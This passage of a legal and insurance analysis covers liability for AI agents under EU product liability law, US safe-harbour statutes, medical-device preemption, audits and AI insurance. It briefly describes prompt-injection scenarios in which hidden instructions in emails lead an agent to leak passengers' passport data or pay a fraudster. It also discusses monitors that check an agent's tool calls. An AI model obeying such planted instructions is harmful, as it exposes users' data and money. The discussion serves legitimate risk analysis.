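The new Directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under the new rules. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer. An airline or hospital that builds its own agent could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

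Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage.

- Death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes.
- Destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

A claimant can also recover financial losses that result from this damage, such as wages lost because of an injury. The passenger who lost $300 because the airline's agent misinformed her about a refund suffered none of the three kinds of damage, so she cannot claim under the Directive even if the agent was defective.

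The limits would also defeat most claims over the PocketOS deletion. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and PocketOS and most of its customers are businesses. The lost data were also for professional use. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim.

The agents that Annex III treats as high-risk mostly cause harm that the Directive does not cover. A rejected job applicant loses a salary and a refused borrower loses a loan, but neither is likely to suffer physical injury or property damage. The two laws overlap much more for medical agents, which can injure patients.

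### A wrong unit and an overdose

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an agent that orders medication. A supplier provides a monitor that blocks any dose above a limit for the patient's weight. Someone at the hospital has set a connected scale to pounds, so a patient weighing 68 kg appears in the system as 150 kg. The agent orders more than twice the safe dose, the monitor allows it, and the patient is injured.

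The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 7 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of connected products. Hospitals can foresee mistakes with units, so a court could well find that an agent that orders medication should detect them. Proving that the monitor correctly applied its limit to the number 150 would not show that the agent could detect such mistakes.

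A court may apply a stricter test to the monitor if the supplier sells it as a safety product. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7(2)(i) requires the court to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A supplier that promised to prevent overdoses would be more exposed to liability than one that promised only to compare each dose with the recorded weight.

Article 9 lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and could include the monitor's rules, its log and the conditions attached to the proof. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a developer that discloses several thousand lines of Lean may have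 to explain them.

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. She could argue that ordering a double dose is an obvious malfunction. If she establishes a defect, and her injury is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

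The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that, even after disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving it. A clear log from a formal monitor may remove these difficulties, and with them the presumption, but only by letting her see what went wrong.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and logs may help, for example by showing that a nurse entered the dose by hand after the agent had proposed a safe one. But the developer may no longer have the logs by the time the patient sues. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months, while the patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The draft standard on logging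 would require companies to keep logs longer when harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and its cause.

### Why following the rules does not prove safety

Breaking safety rules can make a manufacturer's position much worse under the Directive, while following them improves it only a little.

| What the evidence shows | Effect on the patient's claim |
|---|---|
| The agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court must presume a defect unless the developer proves otherwise |
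| The agent met every mandatory requirement | The court considers this, but the patient can still prove a defect |
| A legal requirement itself caused the defect | The developer is not liable |
| The agent followed a voluntary standard or the developer's own rules | The court may consider this, but presumes nothing |

The AI Act's presumption of conformity therefore does not apply to compensation claims. Even if a harmonised standard endorsed a particular formal monitor, the patient could still argue that the agent was unsafe. Compliance would mainly remove one ground on which she could ask the court to presume a defect.

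The difference is easier to justify because companies often assess their own compliance. Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit agents, use an internal procedure without an outside assessor. If that created a presumption of safety, a company could strengthen its defence by certifying itself. The argument is weaker for medical devices that an independent body has examined, and a manufacturer could fairly complain that the examination helps it so little in court.

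The Directive will apply to new medical agents about twenty months before the AI Act's high-risk duties do. Until those duties apply in August 2028, a patient cannot create a presumption of defect by showing that an agent would have failed Articles 9 to 15. But she can already create the presumption by showing a breach of the safety rules for medical devices, if those rules were meant to prevent her kind of injury.

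### Defences for the developer and the supplier

Under Article 11(1)(e), the developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed at the time. This defence does not depend on what the developer itself knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the 1985 directive to mean the most advanced knowledge available, provided it was accessible.

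The defence that a defect was undiscoverable would probably fail for the overdose, because unit errors are well known. It might work for a new kind of attack that no researcher had described. Formal methods make the defence harder to use, because a defect may count as discoverable if an available tool would have found it. For example, a developer could hardly call a contradiction between rules undiscoverable if it never ran a checker that would have exposed it in minutes.

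Manufacturers must also keep up with new knowledge for as long as they control the product, for instance by supplying updates. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the sale if software or a missing safety update within its control caused the defect. If the developer of the medication agent adds a tool for repeat prescriptions without extending the monitor's rules to cover it, the developer remains responsible for any resulting defect. But releasing a better monitor does not in itself make the old version defective.

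Article 18 lets member states keep or introduce rules that remove the defence based on scientific knowledge, though new rules may cover only specific categories of products and must serve the public interest. A developer may therefore have this defence in some member states but not others.

The hospital's mistake with the scale does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. Under Article 13, an attacker's hidden instructions would not reduce it either if a defect in the agent also contributed to the harm. The developer can try to recover money from the hospital under national law, but it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

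The supplier of the monitor has a better defence. It is liable for a defective component that makes the whole product defective, but Article 11(1)(f) protects it if the defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. If the developer wrote the dosing rule and the supplier's monitor enforced it exactly, the proof and the log would be strong evidence that the defect came from the developer's instructions. Formal enforcement is more valuable here than in the rest of the Directive, because this defence depends on whether the monitor did what the developer asked.

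The supplier of a defective monitor might not have to reimburse the developer. Under Article 12, a manufacturer cannot recover from a micro or small enterprise that supplied a defective software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. A start-up selling monitors has reason to ask for such a waiver. A developer that agrees to one should test the monitor more thoroughly, because it will bear the loss if the monitor is defective.

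### What national law has to cover

The Directive does not displace contract claims or fault-based claims under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make the fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

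The withdrawal made little difference to the airline passenger. The airline's agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have covered it. She would also still have had to establish the airline's fault before a court could presume causation. A rejected job applicant lost more, because an employer usually holds the evidence about how its hiring agent works.

Liability can depend heavily on which national rule applies. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code covers intentional or negligent injury to a person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights. It generally does not cover pure economic loss, so the passenger could not use it to recover her fare from the model's developer.

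She has a better claim against the airline under section 280(1), which covers breaches of contractual duties and, together with other provisions, duties owed during negotiations. She has to prove that the airline breached a duty, for instance by giving her false information about the fare, and that the breach caused her loss. The airline then has to prove that it was not responsible for the breach, normally by showing that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

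That reversal gives the airline a strong reason to document its precautions against false answers, such as a program that compares each answer with the fare rules.

Germany's equal treatment law, which implements EU rules against discrimination, similarly helps the rejected job applicant. Under section 22, if she proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. The employer would need evidence of how the agent treated comparable candidates. A log showing that a recruiter approved every rejection would not be enough, because a recruiter can approve a discriminatory ranking.

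## When has meeting a written standard settled the question of care?

The EU's presumption of conformity does not apply to compensation claims, but some other laws protect a company that followed a written standard, even if somebody was harmed. These laws differ in what the standard covers and who checks compliance. The closest precedent for a formally enforced agent policy is an attempt by engineers to define careful driving mathematically, which predates all of the AI laws.

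### Mobileye's formula for a safe distance

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has a formal safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as an interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law. In a negligence claim, RSS would matter at the breach stage, because it defines how a careful driver behaves, on the assumption that drivers owe each other a duty.

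The researchers wanted a proof because test driving could not provide enough evidence. Human drivers cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show statistically that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software.

RSS formalises five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind". For two cars in one lane, the rule requires the rear car to keep a safe distance. The calculation assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may still be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes. The safe distance is the smallest gap that avoids a collision:

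```
d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *t* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at no less than *b_r*, while the front car brakes at no more than *b_f*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is one second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

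| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its original speed while responding | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Extra distance from speeding up | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1 |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 22 m/s | 22² ÷ (2 × 4) | 60.5 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25 |
| Safe distance | | 56.5 |

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b_f*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a later formal verification of the distance rules, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

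The proof is equally valid for every row of the next table, each of which changes one value in the example.

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| The front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s² | 41.5 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Choosing among these values is the legal judgement, and it cannot be settled by mathematics. Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at this speed. A car with an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s² would follow slightly closer than that, at 36.3 metres, and one with an assumed rate of 4 m/s² would stay well behind, at 56.5 metres. The longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour with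 the shorter gap and about 1,170 with the longer one. Somebody has to weigh that lost capacity against the accidents the longer gap would prevent, much as Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the risk.

An unrealistic value can make a car dangerous without affecting the proof. Suppose a developer assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5 m/s², so its own car follows at 41.5 metres. A driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child, and the developer's car hits the driver's car from behind. The log would show that the developer's car kept its required distance and responded correctly. But ordinary cars can brake much harder than 5 m/s², and a court could well find the developer careless for assuming otherwise.

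The researchers acknowledge that assuming the car ahead can brake harder covers more real situations but makes the car behind more defensive, and that assuming every car ahead could stop instantly would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulation should set the values, which could differ for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. If developers set the values, they would also partly decide who is to blame, because RSS holds a car responsible for an accident if it did not respond properly to a dangerous situation.

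### What became of the formula

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions in models of this kind. It lists the assumptions a developer's safety model must include about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not set their values. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still have to justify in court its choice of 4 or 6 m/s² for that braking.

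Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety should not be reduced to a single measure of risk, because a car without a human driver must also stay within legal and ethical limits. For example, a car that reduced total deaths by protecting its passengers at the expense of pedestrians would be hard to call safe. They have also proposed that courts judge a computer driver by the same standard as a human one and hold the manufacturer responsible for the computer's negligence. Under that proposal, a computer driver would be negligent if it failed to avoid an accident that a careful person would have avoided, even if it had followed every formula.

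Koopman has separately pointed out that a car's braking depends on its tyres, its brakes, and the slope and surface of the road, and the car may not have data on all of these. In the example above, a car that sets its following distance for braking at 4 m/s² but manages only 3 is about 20 metres too close. The same problem arises when an airline's checker receives incorrect booking records.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for judging whether a vehicle is acceptably safe. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a study of the rules on automated driving, quotes the Act's requirement that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". English criminal law defines careless driving in almost the same words. A developer could use a formula like Mobileye's as evidence that its vehicle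 meets this standard, but no formula is sufficient under the Act.

The UK standard also has little effect on compensation. Under an earlier Act from 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay people injured in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself, even if no one is shown to have been careless. Care matters more to a separate offence of giving false or misleading safety information. A company has a defence to this offence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

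### Ohio's defence for companies with a security programme

Several US laws go further than these driving rules and attach a fixed legal effect to compliance.

| Law | Condition | Legal effect | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data protection act (2018) | A written security programme based on a recognised framework | A defence to tort claims over data breaches | A court, after the breach |
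| Texas's AI law (in force since January 2026) | None | A presumption of reasonable care when the state seeks a penalty | The attorney general and a court |
| Colorado's AI act (2024, repealed) | Compliance with the act's own duties | A similar presumption when the state sued | The attorney general and a court |
| Federal approval of high-risk medical devices | Approval of the particular device | A bar on most state-law claims about its safety | A federal agency, before sale |

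Ohio's law is closest to what a company with a formal checker might want. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to an industry framework. The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) lists the qualifying frameworks, including several from NIST, the US standards agency, and the federal health data rules for companies they cover.

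Nobody has to certify the programme in advance, but once somebody sues, the company must prove that it qualifies, and the claimant can dispute almost every part of that proof. Asking whether a programme reasonably conforms to a framework is much like asking whether the company took reasonable care. The programme's scale must also suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost and availability of security tools, all of which a jury would weigh in an ordinary negligence case. The company must also have complied with its own programme, so the claimant will look for evidence in the breach that it did not.

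Suppose an attacker tricks an airline's agent into emailing 10,000 passengers' passport details to an outside address. The airline could cite its checker as one of the programme's technical safeguards, but the programme would also need to include administrative and physical safeguards and be designed to protect against anticipated threats. If the airline's risk assessment mentioned hidden instructions in emails and the checker had no rule about them, the defence could fail. The defence covers only tort claims, so passengers could still sue for breach of contract. It also would not apply to a misdirected refund, because that is not a data breach.

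Other states have copied the idea. Connell Foley's *Utah Cybercrime Affirmative Defense SafeHarbor* describes a similar defence in Utah for individuals and businesses. In 2021 Connecticut adopted a weaker version, under which a qualifying company is generally protected from punitive damages but may still have to pay compensation. This version is easier to justify when nobody has checked the company's programme beforehand, because the victim can still be compensated if the programme is wrongly judged adequate.

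There is little evidence of how well these laws work. No reported decision appears to have applied Ohio's defence in the eight years since the state passed it, though the defence may have influenced settlements. No one appears to have shown that it made companies more secure, either. A company might adopt a framework because of the defence, or because its customers and insurers already required one.

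### Presumptions of care in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires courts to presume, without any condition, that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. Most of its prohibitions concern intent, such as developing an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully. The presumption is probably left over from an earlier draft that imposed a duty of care.

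Under a separate provision, a defendant avoids liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as testing or feedback. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with the NIST profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The NIST profile covers managing the risks of AI systems that produce text, images and other content.

Lawyers disagree about how to read this provision. Baker Botts, a law firm, lists substantial compliance with a NIST framework as a safe harbour in its own right. The statute's wording fits a narrower reading, in which compliance helps only a company whose internal review found the violation. A company that followed the framework but learned of the violation only when the attorney general began to investigate would escape a penalty on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. No court has settled the point,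 so a company should not assume that following the framework is enough.

Even on the narrow reading, Texas rewards companies for looking for problems, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that liability can discourage testing. An employer that tests its hiring agent and discovers a violation would be better protected from a state penalty than one that never tested. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar defence, but the company also had to fix the violation it found. The Texas defence does not mention fixing the violation, although another section of the chapter gives companies 60 days to do so after the attorney general notifies them.

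None of this helps a company sued by an injured person. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas chapter, apart from some sanctions by licensing agencies, and the presumption and the defence apply to lawsuits the state brings. Penalties can reach $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure. A passenger suing an airline for negligence would still have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, and the airline would have no statutory presumption to rely on.

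Colorado's 2024 AI act required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, together with risk-management programmes, impact assessments and notices to consumers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). If the attorney general sued, a company that had met the act's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The act gave individuals no right to sue, but many people feared that private claimants would try to exploit its ambiguities.

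No court applied the presumption. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a bill that repealed and replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The repeal is weak evidence against presumptions in general, because legislators removed the whole duty of care, not just the presumption attached to it.

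Colorado's replacement law may make good records more useful. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the old act made developers and deployers jointly liable, while the new law divides liability by fault and limits a developer's share to uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. If a hiring agent discriminates because an employer changed one of its formal rules, a precise log could show who made the change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other. Goodwin also expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, which they can do without a presumption.

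### Why federal approval protects makers of medical devices

Compliance has its strongest effect in the law on medical devices. In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic, alleging that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture broke New York law.

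In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred Riegel's claims over a Medtronic balloon catheter because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device before sale. The statute stops states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the court treated a jury's finding of negligence as such a requirement. Riegel's lawyers therefore could not argue to a jury that a careful manufacturer would have designed a stronger balloon. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* notes that the decision was 8 to 1 and covers strict liability and implied warranty as well as negligence.

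This protection follows a thorough review. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and approves a device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. It examines the manufacturer's studies, the design and the labelling, and weighs the likely benefits against the risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that would affect safety and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The FDA can withdraw its approval.

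A lighter review does not bring the same protection. Manufacturers can sell many devices after showing through the 510(k) process that the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device that had gone through this process, because the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave full approval to 32. Those figures predate *Riegel*, so they cannot show whether legal protection has since led more manufacturers to seek full approval.

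Even full approval does not bar every claim. A patient may still be able to sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by making a catheter with thinner walls than the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court left such "parallel" claims open in *Riegel*. A log or a proof that the product matched its approved specification would be very useful in defending against such a claim.

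Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Riegel*, arguing that Congress had not intended to take away injured patients' right to sue. That right matters because an approved device can still cause harm. The FDA approved one heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived, because the alternatives were worse. That may be the right decision for patients as a group, but it does not justify denying compensation to a child injured by an avoidable flaw.

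A formal proof covers much less than FDA approval. Suppose a developer proves that its medication agent can never order a dose above a recorded limit. The FDA would also check whether the limit is right, whether hospitals can enter patients' weights reliably, and whether the label warns of the remaining risks. If the FDA approved the whole agent after such a review, *Riegel* would presumably protect the developer. The developer would then need the agency's permission for safety-related changes, which could be a serious burden for a product whose underlying model changes every few months.

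### Audits of large AI developers

Independent audits could supply some of the checking that Ohio's law lacks. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. An auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result.

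The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, but it sets no minimum level of safety. Modest commitments could therefore make the audit easier to pass. The act also concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an audit would reveal little about whether an airline's agent handles refunds properly.

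Passing the audit has no stated effect in a damages claim. The act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The act also creates no private right to sue, so a failed audit would not in itself entitle an injured person to compensation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York's law on frontier models also expressly rules out private claims for violations, while California's has no equally explicit bar.

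An audit report could still matter as evidence. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, including any material deviations from the act's requirements. If the auditor finds that the developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, and the test would have revealed the fault that later injured someone, the claimant has a strong argument on both breach and causation. A clean report would help the developer, but a jury could still conclude that its framework was inadequate.

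Other proposals would change who performs the audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal to license independent verification organisations that large developers would hire, and a Virginia law that directs officials to study the idea. Licensing would give courts more reason to trust an auditor's findings, but would not by itself give a developer the immunity that Haykel's "carrot" would offer.

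The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories later agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee review by the same date.

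None of these commitments concerns liability for damages. A developer might offer its auditor's findings as evidence of care, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. So a developer sued early in 2027 might be able to prove only that it had hired an auditor.

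## How do insurers treat verified controls?

Unlike a court, an insurer has to judge a company's precautions before an accident, and it loses money if it misjudges them. An insurer could therefore reward an airline for its formal checker before any court or legislature does. So far, no insurer appears to have announced a lower price or better terms for a formally verified control. Many have instead begun to exclude AI from their ordinary cover.

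### Which insurance pays for an agent's mistake

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines liability insurance as paying damages and legal costs when somebody outside the company makes a claim, and first-party insurance as covering the company's own losses. Liability insurance therefore does not cover a refund that an airline's agent pays to a passenger who was not owed it. Crime insurance may not cover it either. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a buyers' guide from the large insurer Chubb, warns that many crime policies exclude pure error. A checker that blocks only these refunds saves the airline money without reducing what its liability insurer pays out.

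When somebody else suffers the loss, the kind of harm largely determines which insurance responds. The table applies Chubb's guide to an airline.

| What the agent does | Insurance most likely to respond |
|---|---|
| Gives passengers wrong information that costs them money | Technology errors and omissions, or professional indemnity |
| Reveals passengers' data after reading hidden instructions | Cyber |
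| Defames somebody | Media liability, sometimes general liability |
| Pays the wrong person | Crime, or errors and omissions, depending on the wording |

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers financial loss caused by mistakes in a company's services. Chubb advises buyers to check whether an AI error falls within the "professional services" that their insurance covers. An airline sells flights, not advice or technology, so it could have no policy that clearly covers a wrong answer about fares. A faulty checker can also cause a loss itself. If it stopped the airline from selling tickets for a day, cyber or property insurance might cover the lost income. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says either may cover business interruptions caused by AI failures.

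An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a company and on what terms, might refuse to insure an agent that can pay refunds without a checker, or charge less if the airline has one. The underwriter might also cap what the insurer pays for refund claims, or exclude refunds that bypass the checker. Chubb suggests asking whether the controls an underwriter expects will be warranties, which are promises a company can lose its cover for breaking.

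A checker's log may also help an insurer even when the checker fails. Chubb expects defence costs to rise because AI is opaque, and a log that shows what went wrong would make a claim cheaper to investigate and settle.

### The new AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, so it could cover an agent's mistakes by default. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are replacing this "silent" cover with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI risks than cover them.

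The best-known exclusions come from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard insurance forms for the US market. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add them to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, describes three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate insurance for products and completed work.

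The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. A language model fits that definition even when the harm comes from an action it took. A Datalog checker falls outside the definition because it isn't trained on data, but installing one would not take the agent outside the exclusion. The published descriptions mention no exception for agents with safeguards.

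If a hotel's AI agent wrongly tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dish contains no nuts, general liability insurance would normally cover her injury. It would not if the hotel's insurer had added the CG 40 47 exclusion to the policy. That exclusion makes little difference to an airline passenger who loses $300, because general liability insurance rarely covers purely financial loss.

An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more to that passenger, because it is written for E&O insurance as well as cover for directors and trustees. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, and it extends to a company's AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An airline with this exclusion might have no cover for a claim that it wrote a bad refund rule,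 however well its checker enforced the rule. Insure Your Agent, an insurance website, lists AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity among other insurers that have filed exclusions.

It is unclear how many companies these exclusions affect. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He defended the forms, saying that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the company at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption, but noted that broad exclusions make insurance less attractive to businesses that use AI everywhere. Courts had not yet decided a leading case on how to interpret the exclusions.

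### Insurance written for AI errors

Specialist insurers have started selling some of the cover that others are removing. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at the launch of a product from the insurer Chaucer and the Canadian firm Armilla that it covers false or misleading output, worsening performance, other departures from expected behaviour, and legal defence. Armilla is a coverholder, which means insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have authorised it to issue insurance on their behalf. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and announced better cover for autonomous agents.

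Chaucer also offers a combined arrangement in which its own insurance pays first for data breaches and outages, and Armilla's pays for erroneous output or agent actions where no cyber event occurred. If an agent reads hidden instructions in an email and then pays a fraudster, the loss could fall under either policy. A log like FORGE's, which records what the agent had read before it tried to pay, could help determine which one applies.

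Large insurers have entered the market too. Big "I" mentions cover from Munich Re, and Insure Your Agent reports that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell through Lloyd's, promised cover for financial losses from negligent AI output without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Insurance is easier to buy without such audits, but an airline then has little chance to show that its checker is better than anyone else's.

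### What AIUC-1 asks about an agent's actions

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, ties insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces AIUC-1's requirements and controls as of July 2026. AIUC submitted it to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

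Requirement D003 calls for safeguards against unauthorised tool calls. It recommends controls such as restricting an agent to approved tools, checking a request's details before it executes, and capping transactions. AIUC illustrates these controls with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Requirement D004 also calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months.

AIUC-1 comes closest to describing a reference monitor in an optional control under requirement B006, which suggests "pre-execution authorization hooks" that check tool calls against a defined policy before they run. The standard does not specify how a hook should check a call, so an AI judge might qualify as easily as a Datalog checker. It also does not mention deterministic controls, formal verification or proofs. An airline could offer FORGE as evidence for both requirements, but it would still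 need the quarterly tests, and nothing in the standard gives it more credit than an airline with a weaker check would get.

AIUC wants assessors to examine the whole system as the company has configured it, including tools, permissions and connected data, not just the checker. It also wants them to reassess the affected parts when any of these change. This is reasonable, because FORGE's guarantee depends on the same things. AIUC also prefers records of tool calls and "policy-gate outcomes" to a model's own account of its reasoning, and a formal checker produces such records as it runs.

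AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's objection that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Credit-rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate, had a similar conflict and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. That reply is weaker the more of each loss AIUC passes to other insurers.

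*What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI*, a renewal guide on the State of AI website, says that several ordinary insurers have also added questions on AI governance, data handling and human oversight to their 2026 application forms. An airline could describe its checker in its answers. Some underwriters may privately give credit for a proof, but the published standards and guides concentrate on testing, monitoring, access limits and human approval.

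### Pricing a control that removes one of three causes

Insurers start with the expected loss, which is the chance of each kind of claim multiplied by its likely cost, then add an amount for expenses, profit and the capital they must hold in case of a bad year. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. A proof that certain refunds cannot happen provides none of these figures, so the insurer still has to work out how often the agent would have attempted them and what they would have cost.

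Suppose an airline wants insurance against three kinds of claim, with the invented figures below. Each claim is on behalf of thousands of passengers, because a company normally pays the first part of any claim itself, so a single $300 claim would never reach the insurer.

| Cause of loss | Chance in a year | Cost to the insurer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
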